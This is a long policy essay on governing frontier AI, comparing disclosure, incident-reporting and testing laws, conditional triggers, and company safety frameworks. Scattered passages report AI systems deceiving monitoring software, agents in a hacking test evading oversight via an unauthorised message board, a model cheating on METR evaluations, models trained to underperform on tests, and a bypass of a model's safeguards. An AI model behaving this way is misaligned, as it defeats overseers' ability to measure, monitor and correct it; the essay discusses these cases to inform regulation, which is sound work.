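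Their model assumes neutrality towards risk, so a 1% chance of losing $100 billion is as bad as a certain loss of $1 billion. They point out that this assumption matters much more when the possible harm is extinction, and cite the economist Charles Jones, who studied the choice between faster growth from AI and a small chance that it kills everyone. In his model, the answer depends heavily on how much extra consumption is worth to people who are already well off. If each increase adds less to their well-being than the last, and the total has an upper limit, even enormous growth may not justify a small risk to their lives, though the same risk can be acceptable if there is no such limit.

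The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model also face a disaster they can't recover from, but they would lose only their future profits, so they race in some cases where a government that counted everyone else's losses would want them to stop. The model also assumes that the companies know the risk, which leaves out the problem of estimating it. Before a disaster that nobody could survive, the only evidence comes from theory, tests and smaller accidents, none of which directly shows how likely the disaster is.

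## What can governments do now to learn sooner?

Waiting is worthwhile only if a government learns something in the meantime, and it will learn little about frontier AI unless companies share information with it or it can test their models. Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, therefore want governments to spend heavily on learning while postponing most restrictions, an approach they call "radical optionality". Optionality is a government's ability to choose well among many responses later because it has already built up knowledge, staff and legal powers.

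### The argument for radical optionality

Winter and Bullock assume that transformative AI might arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do, what dangers it will bring or how best to handle them. They also assume that a technology of such military importance will eventually need some government oversight, and that governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology arrives to start.

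The fourth assumption matters most for timing, because a government that could set up an expert agency in six months would have little reason to start now. Britain's experience supports this assumption, since its AI Security Institute had more than two years of practice before it tested Claude Mythos Preview. The first assumption is less demanding than it seems. In a July article restating the argument, Bullock (2026) says that even a small chance of transformative AI is enough for the argument to hold, and extends the period to about 15 years.

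Winter and Bullock reject leaving AI to the market. They think people who favour this usually assume, without saying so, that AI will not become very powerful, because hardly anyone, even among those who dislike regulation, would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons.

Winter and Bullock also reject the strict early rules that the strong form of the precautionary principle would demand. Some scholars who defend such rules argue that human extinction would be an infinite loss, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that research would continue in authoritarian countries, and that AI might itself prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. Their reply is enough to show that the argument from infinite loss does not settle the matter, but not that the benefits outweigh the dangers. They base that further claim on a rough rule that new technologies have usually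 done more good than harm, which is a weak guide to a technology they expect to be unlike almost all the others.

### What each instrument lets a government see

A transparency rule makes companies publish information, so academics, campaigners and officials can all check it. A reporting rule sends information to a government office in confidence, so it can cover trade secrets and security weaknesses that would be dangerous to publish. Winter and Bullock recommend using both.

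The Biden administration proposed a federal reporting rule that, by its own estimate, would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. Companies suggested changes but did not object to the basic idea. Some conservatives objected to the administration's use of the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest. Officials abandoned the proposal after Trump revoked Biden's executive order.

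Incident reports cover what has already gone wrong. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney proposes adding an agency to investigate AI incidents, modelled on America's National Transportation Safety Board, which works out why aircraft crash. The agency would also study near misses, which are more common than disasters and can reveal the same faults. Watney runs public policy at Coefficient Giving, a funder that supports this kind of work.

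All these reports contain only what managers chose to write down. Employees can reveal more if they won't be fired for it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects staff who warn the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger. If an employee shows that her warning contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her anyway. But this protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may have to rely on older California law, which protects people who report that their employer broke a law.

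That leaves out dangers that are legal. Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have legally released a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview without warning anyone. A federal bill from Republican senator Chuck Grassley would protect employees who report such dangers to the government. EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but it generally does not protect those who report dangers that break no EU law.

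An independent audit can check whether a company followed its safety plan and whether the plan was any good. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 53 required yearly audits but delayed them until 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require audits. Illinois will require them from 2028, so Stokes's questions about how auditors would train and stay independent will soon need answers.

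Government testing depends least on what a company says about its own model. The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which shares results with its British counterpart. Bullock says the British institute receives ten times as much money. Watney estimates that CAISI would need about $84 million a year to do the work assigned to it in Trump's AI Action Plan. He also proposes an "observatory" that would use very large amounts of computing power to find the most that the best models could do on dangerous tasks. Its results could give hospitals or power companies time to improve their defences before weaker, cheaper models reached the same level.

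All of this requires people who understand the results. Bullock mentions ten-figure pay offers from Meta to top AI researchers, which no civil service could match. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency, and Watney suggests arranging their security clearances quickly. New York will pay for staff by charging large developers the full cost of the office that oversees them.

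Money will not help if experts expect politicians to overrule them. A reader who replied to Bullock pointed out that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal regulator of technology companies. The reader argued that it is hard to build an expert staff in an agency whose leaders the president can all fire at will.

### The four main sets of rules

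California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier developers. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, whose final text is in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies many of the definitions in California's SB 53 almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes the three states' laws as substantially harmonised and expects companies to treat them as a national standard.

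The EU's Code of Practice spells out how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as California | Frontier developers; most duties apply only to large ones | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP |
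| What the public sees | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Same as California | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries, where they would help to reduce risk |
| What officials see in confidence | Summaries of risks from models used inside the company, normally every three months | Same as California | Regular summaries of the same risks | Detailed safety frameworks and model reports, though not in every case |
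| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | European AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Compulsory outside checks | None | None | Yearly audits | Outside tests of models, with exceptions |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
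| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that California and New York require identical frameworks, but the wording of the two laws differs. California asks a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, such as securing model weights, while New York asks it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A vague framework that satisfied California's law might therefore fail to satisfy New York's.

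The state fines are tiny for companies of this size. At an annualised revenue of $65 billion, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, and 3% of that revenue would be almost $2 billion. Earlier versions of the California and New York laws set higher fines. Late changes to California's SB 53 cut its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis, and IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that New York's original bill set fines of up to $10 million and $30 million. The Illinois figures come from Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments.

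### Who would learn of an incident, and when

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, a large developer discovers that a model in everyday use inside the company has been deceiving the software that monitors it. Nobody has been hurt, but the deception has made a catastrophe materially more likely. California and New York count this as a "critical safety incident", and suppose that Illinois does too.

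| Regime | Who learns first | Latest time | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 16 March | An anonymous entry in the yearly report due on 1 January 2028 |
| New York | The office in the Department of Financial Services | 9 a.m. on 4 March | An anonymous entry in the first yearly report, also due on 1 January 2028 |
| Illinois | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | 9 a.m. on 4 March | An anonymous entry in a report on incidents |
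| EU | Possibly nobody, unless serious harm or a security breach follows | 2 to 15 days after the company learns of its model's role | Nothing by a fixed date |

If the incident put lives in immediate danger, all three states would require the company to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the 72 hours in Illinois start once the company knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. New York has a similar rule, so a company cannot gain time in either state by delaying a formal finding.

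No state is required to share the reports it receives with the federal government. California's officials may do so, but must first consider trade secrets and security. Winter and Bullock advised against an arrangement much like this one. They think confidential reports should go to a federal agency, because states generally cannot process such information securely or make much use of it.

If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, California and New York would require a report only if the theft led to death or injury. By then the thieves might have had the model for months. The EU Code handles this better, since it treats the theft of weights as a serious security breach and gives a company five days to report it.

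The attack on Hugging Face shows how uncertain these definitions are. It killed nobody and did far less than the $1 billion of damage that SB 53 counts as a catastrophe. OpenAI might still have had to report it, because SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, and the agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. The law excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but this was a test of hacking. But METR found that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test scored them, so OpenAI could have argued that the deception did not make a catastrophe more likely. Hugging Face could also have reported the attack itself, because California accepts reports from the public, though the state would not have had to review the report.

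### What the rules have produced so far

Only SB 53 and the EU Code applied during 2026. California opened a website for submitting reports, but the page describing it, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, does not give the number received. SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law, so journalists cannot use that law to demand copies. The first count should appear in a report from the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) that is due to the legislature on 1 January 2027. That report will be anonymized and may omit anything that would reveal trade secrets or endanger public safety.

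The most visible results of SB 53 are the frameworks and system cards that companies publish. A developer can use a system card to meet the law's requirement to publish a report with each new model. But leading companies wrote such documents before any law required them, so it is hard to say how much SB 53 has added. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that state laws mostly make an existing practice compulsory. This still has some value, because a company can no longer quietly stop publishing these documents.

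SB 53 also gives the documents legal force. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied this, saying it needed those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. Before 2026 this would have been an argument about a broken promise, but under SB 53 the attorney general can seek a fine if a large developer does not follow its framework. However, the company writes the framework and may weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

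### How much spending can uncertainty justify?

Winter and Bullock want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount" on keeping their options open. They argue that even if the money for a measure has a 95% chance of being wasted, a 5% chance of helping with the most important invention in history would justify the cost a thousand times over.

The argument requires an estimate of how much the measure would help if it worked, because a measure can concern a very important invention and still make little difference to how it turns out. A measure with a 5% chance of success is worth its cost if success would be worth more than 20 times as much. For Watney's $84 million CAISI budget, that means about $1.7 billion a year, which seems plausible if better testing could prevent a single large cyberattack. For the expected benefits to be a thousand times the cost, success would have to be worth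 about $1.7 trillion.

Without such estimates, the argument would justify almost any project with "AI safety" in its title. Governments also have limited expertise, as well as limited money. If only 200 people can run advanced tests of AI models, a useless programme that employs 50 of them leaves 150 for the useful ones. Winter and Bullock do warn against measures that backfire, and the measures they propose are mostly cheap. Their conclusion that governments should spend much more on testing and staff is therefore easier to accept than their claim that the cost hardly matters.

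### Information without the power to act

Suppose compulsory reports have a 10% chance of revealing a danger in time to prevent a $10 billion loss. The reports would be worth $1 billion if the government could certainly act on them, $500 million if it had only a 50% chance of having the legal power to act, and nothing if nobody could act.

SB 53 is open to this criticism because the Office of Emergency Services can receive an alarming summary but cannot use the law to stop the company from running the model. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law a "foundational but limited" regime and asks whether disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk.

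Supporters answer that disclosure helps legislators write better laws later, which is how Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the purpose of SB 53. Published reports can also prompt customers, insurers or other governments to act without a new law. But confidential reports can do this only if officials pass them on, and the states treat most information about models used inside companies as confidential.

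Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their proposals because a government could abuse them. They point to the Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic, in which officials seemed to be using wartime powers to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation. They add that in a real emergency, people might want the government to be able to take the same actions quickly.

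Existing legal powers can also be poorly suited to the risks of AI. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The department did not need a law on frontier AI to do this, but an order aimed at foreigners does nothing about a criminal inside the United States, or about a model that is dangerous inside the company that made it. A government that collects information without deciding in advance how it may respond is likely to use whatever power is available. This is a reason to create narrow powers early, supervised by courts and legislators.

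### Early rules that are hard to undo

Winter and Bullock oppose strict early rules partly because rules tend to outlast the reasons for them. Disclosure laws could do the same. New York copied California's threshold of 10^26 operations, so any mistake in it is now in at least two laws. If a developer finds a way to train a dangerous model with a tenth of that compute, neither law will cover it.

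SB 1047's threshold of $100 million in training costs would also have become outdated quickly. In January 2025, five months after California's legislature passed the bill, DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million, not counting earlier experiments.

Winter and Bullock propose letting an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition. California has gone only part of the way, because its Department of Technology must recommend changes every year from 2027 but the legislature has to pass them. Relying on agencies also has drawbacks, since voters have less control over them and courts have recently limited how much power Congress can give them.

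The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office wide discretion over which models pose systemic risk, but the law is still rigid in regulating models rather than companies. According to Winter and Bullock, it is often unclear whether a company that modifies a model has made a new one, with all the duties that follow.

Congress could replace the state laws with a single federal one. The states have prepared for this by letting developers meet some duties through equivalent federal rules. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says California and New York allow this only for incident reports, while Illinois also requires the federal rules to match its requirements for risk assessments and audits. Winter and Bullock would accept a federal replacement, but not a federal ban that removed state laws without replacing them. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so they think it probably wouldn't soon repeal such a ban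 or fill the gap.

### A policy that suits the industry

Companies have good reason to prefer a policy that postpones restrictions and charges most of the cost to taxpayers. The Future of Life Institute's *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, a podcast episode with Bullock, lists "industry convenience concerns" among its topics. Anthropic says on its *Policy* page that it has advocated all four sets of rules in the table.

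The changes to SB 53 make the concern more serious. Legislators cut the maximum fine, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and moved risk assessments of models used inside companies from public documents into confidential summaries. All three changes favored developers, and the last two also reduced what outsiders can learn, even though the law's purpose was to inform them.

Winter and Bullock reply that people who want stricter rules should also support their proposals, which have a realistic chance of passing and do not stop anyone from campaigning for more. Bullock also thinks a capable government would benefit both the public and companies, because it could respond with targeted rules if the public suddenly demanded regulation. Winter and Bullock do not trust companies to govern themselves, because private firms put their shareholders first and a voluntary standard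 cannot bind a company that decides to ignore it.

These replies are reasonable as long as mild laws lead to stronger ones when the evidence justifies them. But a mild law can make legislators feel they have dealt with the problem. Illinois added audits less than a year after California left them out, which suggests that state legislators, at least, don't feel that way yet.

### When transparency is no longer enough

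Amodei supported transparency laws for much the same reasons as Winter and Bullock. He writes that detailed rules in 2023 and 2024 would probably have missed the most important risks, so it made more sense to have developers disclose their tests and incidents. Legislators could use what they learned to write precise laws once the risks became clearer. By June 2026 he thought that time had come and that the United States needed "more serious and binding regulation", modelled on how the government regulates aircraft. He proposes outside tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and would let the government block a release.

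His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic chose to tell the public about the model's abilities, and the British government confirmed them with its own tests. He cites nothing that a company reported because SB 53 required it. The episode is therefore better evidence for government testing than for compulsory disclosure, which had been in force in California for only three months when Anthropic announced the model.

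Winter and Bullock also expect that preparation will not be enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. Their essay came out in the same month that Mythos Preview was announced, and they used Mythos Preview only to argue for protecting whistleblowers. In July, after Amodei had changed his position, Bullock still advised governments to avoid over-regulating in the short term. Neither he nor Winter has named a test result or event that should prompt a government to move from preparation to restrictions.

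## How can rules take effect only when a danger appears?

A legislature can decide today how it will respond if a particular danger appears later. It can pass a conditional rule, also called an if-then commitment, which takes effect only when a stated condition is met. This condition, called the trigger, has to be measurable.

Someone who thinks AI will never help a beginner make a biological weapon gives up little by accepting a rule that takes effect only if it does. Congress can also debate the rule at length before an emergency instead of during one. But legislators must describe the danger before anyone has seen it, which is hard.

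### The parts of a conditional rule

Suppose Congress wanted to restrict models that are dangerously good at hacking. The law would have to name a measurement, such as the share of a set of hacking challenges that a model completes in a government test, and a threshold, say 50%. Someone, perhaps the director of CAISI (the government's testing centre), would have to decide whether a model had crossed it. The law would also have to set the consequence, such as allowing the developer to offer the model only to organisations the government has vetted. It would also need a way to change or end the rule, such as a yearly review of the challenges and an expiry date.

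On the British government's hacking tests, this invented rule would have caught Claude Mythos Preview but no model from a year earlier.

If the law named no decision-maker, a developer and a regulator could argue about the score for months while the model was on sale. If the consequence were very severe, an official might hesitate to declare that a model had crossed the threshold. Without a review, the challenges would become outdated as companies fixed the flaws they were based on.

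The threshold also has to leave time for the response. If an ability doubles every *d* days and the government needs *L* days to act, a rule meant to prevent a danger at level *D* should have its trigger at

T = D × 2^(−L/d)

For example, suppose models become dangerous at a time horizon of 100 hours, and that horizons double every 131 days. A government that can respond in 30 days can set the trigger at about 85 hours. One that needs a year to hire staff and write procedures has to set it at 14.5 hours, so it will restrict many models that are not yet dangerous.

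### Inputs, abilities and harm

A trigger can depend on what a developer put into a model, what the model can do in tests, or what it has already done in the world.

| Trigger | Example | Warning time | False alarms | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training inputs | More than 10^25 FLOP, or more than $100 million | Longest, because a developer can estimate inputs before training | Many, because most large models do no great harm | Use more efficient methods, or improve the model after training |
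| Tested capability | Completing half of a set of hacking challenges | Weeks or months before release, if testing starts early | Fewer, if the test is good | Choose an easy test, or train the model to do badly on it |
| Observed harm | An attack that does $1 billion of damage | None for the first victims | Few, though people may dispute the cause | Conceal the incident or blame something else |

Suppose developers train 20 models above a compute threshold in a year, and one is dangerous. A rule that blocked the release of every model above the threshold would stop 19 harmless ones. Suppose instead that the rule only requires these models to be tested, and the test flags nine in ten dangerous models but also one in ten harmless ones. On average, it will flag 0.9 dangerous models and 1.9 harmless ones, so about two in three flagged models will be harmless. That many false alarms is tolerable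 if a flag leads to another month of testing, but not if it leads to a permanent ban.

It therefore makes sense to use inputs to decide which models to test, and test results to decide which models need safeguards. Observed harm is a poor trigger for rules meant to prevent a catastrophe, but a useful one for rules about dangers that nobody thought to test for.

### The European Union's compute threshold

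The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will. If the developer thinks its model is an exception, it has to make that case to the Commission. Unless the Commission agrees, the developer has to test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It considers factors such as the model's size, test results and number of users.

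The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary law. This is much faster than amending the AI Act, though the European Parliament and the member states' governments normally have three months to object.

It is less clear which way the Commission should move the threshold. As computing power gets cheaper, more ordinary models cross it. Epoch AI had counted over 30 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. But better methods also let developers reach a given ability with less compute. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds every year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years, which is below the threshold. Raising the threshold would catch fewer ordinary models but miss more of the efficient ones, and lowering it would do the opposite.

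### What the DeepSeek comparison leaves out

SB 1047 would have covered a new model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but the bill fixed the dollar threshold except for inflation adjustments. When DeepSeek reported a training cost of under $6 million, the $100 million threshold looked badly out of date.

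DeepSeek's number covers a single training run of V3, the base model from which the company made its well-known reasoning model. DeepSeek multiplied about 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The total leaves out earlier research and experiments, salaries, and the price of buying the chips, so a new company with $6 million could not have produced V3.

These omissions matter less for SB 1047 than they seem to, because the bill also counted only the computing power used in training, at market rental prices. By that method, V3 cost about an eighteenth of the threshold. Measuring FLOP instead of dollars would not have brought V3 under the rules either, because a standard estimate from its size and training data gives roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, below both the EU's and California's thresholds.

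The comparison also leaves out whether V3 was dangerous. If V3 could not have caused the critical harms that SB 1047 was meant to prevent, the bill did not need to cover it. A richer company could also use DeepSeek's methods and get a stronger model for its $100 million, so the threshold might still have covered the most capable models of the day. The threshold's weakness would have appeared a year or two later, when smaller developers could match those models for much less money. Some of those developers, like DeepSeek, would have published the weights.

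### When a test gives three answers

A capability trigger is closer to what legislators care about, but the result can depend on how the testers score the model. In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that often cheated by exploiting faults in the tests. When METR (2026) counted the cheating attempts as failures, which is its normal practice, the model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours. It was 71 hours when METR discarded those attempts and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

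If a law had set its trigger at 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers its tasks unreliable, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below the threshold on the normal scoring and well above it on the other two. The normal scoring suits anyone who wants to know whether a model can do the work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this scoring puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old. But finding an unintended way past a test is also a worrying ability, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

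Congress could write the scoring method into the law, but this would create a bad incentive. If cheating counts as failure, a developer that doesn't correct its model's cheating gets a lower score and stays below the threshold for longer.

Even with an agreed method, the measurement would be too imprecise to settle a court case. METR's 95% confidence interval is 5 to 40 hours for the lowest estimate and 13 to 11,400 hours for the middle one, and both include the 16-hour threshold. Neither estimate would be enough if the regulator had to prove that the model was above the threshold, but either would bring the rule into force if the developer had to prove that it was below. Putting the burden on the developer, however, would also have meant that the rule covered Claude Opus 4.6 in February, since its interval reached about 60 hours.

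A legislature could make the trigger harder to game by requiring several different tests, or by letting a panel weigh test results alongside other evidence. But either approach would also give more discretion to whoever makes the decision.

### Triggers that a company can rewrite

AI companies have written conditional rules for themselves since 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sorts models by their dangerous abilities and sets safeguards for each level, the highest of which is "Critical". According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold*, a model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can independently find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems, or if it can carry out a complete attack on a hardened target from only a high-level instruction.

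OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. OpenAI had concluded this the night before. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and planned more testing before any release. Later in August, it paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company strengthened its safeguards during training because of the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra.

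According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company was confident enough by 1 September to designate Astra as Critical, its first model at that level. It began releasing the model two days later. As Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported, the company restricted access to the strongest hacking tools and warned that its safeguards might mistakenly interrupt legitimate work.

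OpenAI lost time to the trigger before Astra was on sale, and it acted on incomplete evidence 25 days before it made the designation. But OpenAI wrote the definition, ran the evaluations, chose the safeguards and decided when they were good enough. It had also changed what the trigger required. Under the 2023 version of the framework, OpenAI could not release a model whose risk remained above "Medium" after safeguards, or continue to develop one that remained Critical. The 2025 version requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and it allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection.

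Anthropic changed its rules more openly. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, it had promised since 2023 to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for what its models could do. A new version, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

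The best argument for Anthropic's change is that if one careful company pauses, a less careful one may take the lead. This is a serious argument, and it fits some economic models of AI races. But it was also true in 2023, when the promise helped Anthropic's reputation and was unlikely to require any sacrifice soon. Anthropic withdrew the promise less than two months before it announced Mythos Preview. Nothing public shows that one caused the other, but the timing illustrates how a company may reconsider a promise as the time to keep it gets closer.

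Amodei has a point that companies need to be able to correct bad safety rules quickly. But a customer or a government cannot rely on a trigger that the company can change whenever it becomes expensive. A law would also solve much of the problem with rivals, because it would bind them too, at least those in the same country.

### Anthropic's proposal for compulsory tests

In June 2026 Anthropic asked for such a law in its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026). The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The financial tests would exempt small companies, even one with a dangerous model. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and suggests that a capability threshold may then make sense.

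Covered developers would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would also have to engage an independent evaluator and give them access to its best models and unredacted reports. The evaluator would publish a review of the developer's risk assessment, including any disagreements with it.

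A company that chooses its own evaluator will be tempted to choose a lenient one. Under the framework, government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. A common industry fund could pay the evaluators, so that none would depend on one client.

A government agency could then act if a developer failed to publish the required reports, hired an evaluator who was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer corrected the problem, and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

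Anthropic offers several ways to keep the agency from misusing this power. One would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. If government testers found a danger that the private evaluator had missed, the agency could not block the model based on their finding. Although Amodei compares his plan to aircraft regulation, this option would make the agency much weaker than the Federal Aviation Administration, which grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 on its own judgement.

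Anthropic privately gave some members of Congress a draft bill based on the framework, and Politico made the draft public on 16 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only a federal judge in Washington could order the suspension, at the Commerce Department's request.

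"Imminent" is harder to prove than the "significant" risk in the June framework. The draft would also override some state laws, including some of California's. In June, Anthropic said Congress should override such laws only if it passed a rigorous federal law.

The blogger thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that the draft combined strong limits on state law with weaker enforcement than the FRONTIER Act. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" but thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gave the government little power to write new rules or order an emergency shutdown. He conceded that those were the powers that a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse.

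Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes his promise to revise the section on state laws. On blocking models, Cimino said the aim was to let the Commerce Department go to court over a model with dangerous abilities and insufficient safeguards, backed by an independent evaluator's assessment.

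### Who should do the checking?

In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. An industry body could pay enough to hire good engineers, and could change its tests without waiting for Congress. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the idea, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake.

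The comparison is imperfect because AI has no equivalent of the laws and government agency that support FINRA. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, explain that FINRA enforces federal securities laws and that the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees and approves its work. They also cite Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, which found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that support.

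Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would give the government a larger role. Under her framework of 7 October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write safety standards for models that could cause catastrophic harm. Government and independent experts would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check before release that developers met the standards, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. In July she argued that federal experts, including those at the national laboratories, should lead the testing, and she was sceptical of letting companies certify themselves, according to EIN Presswire's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. The laboratories already employ people who understand nuclear and biological weapons, expertise that a private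 evaluator would struggle to match.

Her framework matters more now that the Democrats have won the Senate, because she could chair the committee. The libertarian Cato Institute's response was mixed. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) accepts that a federal framework could help consumers and companies, but only if it replaces state laws, because he thinks differing state rules are costly and confusing.

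Ramzanali and Lenhart would go further by creating a new expert agency with powers over competition, personal data and safety testing. They argue that the government has spent decades stretching old laws to cover new technologies, and that a rule for a few frontier companies would be another partial fix. They are probably right that AI raises problems in all three areas, but a law that tries to solve them together will attract more opponents than a narrow testing law. The agency would also need time to recruit staff and write its rules, so a narrow law could take effect sooner.

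In September, Senate negotiators from both parties were discussing a "duty of care", which has no numerical trigger. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. Such a duty can cover dangers that nobody listed in advance. But developers would not know beforehand what counted as reasonable, and officials would have more room to treat companies differently.

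### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government that can block dangerous models can also punish a company it dislikes. The Trump administration's use of export controls against Anthropic in June 2026 made this objection concrete.

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that let developers show the government new models before release, for a review of up to 30 days. The review was voluntary, and the order expressly created no licensing requirement. Anthropic let officials examine Fable 5 in advance, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), and then released it. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. It could not sort its users by nationality that quickly, so it switched the models off for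 everyone.

A senior White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that made the model usable as a cyberweapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, an investor in Anthropic.

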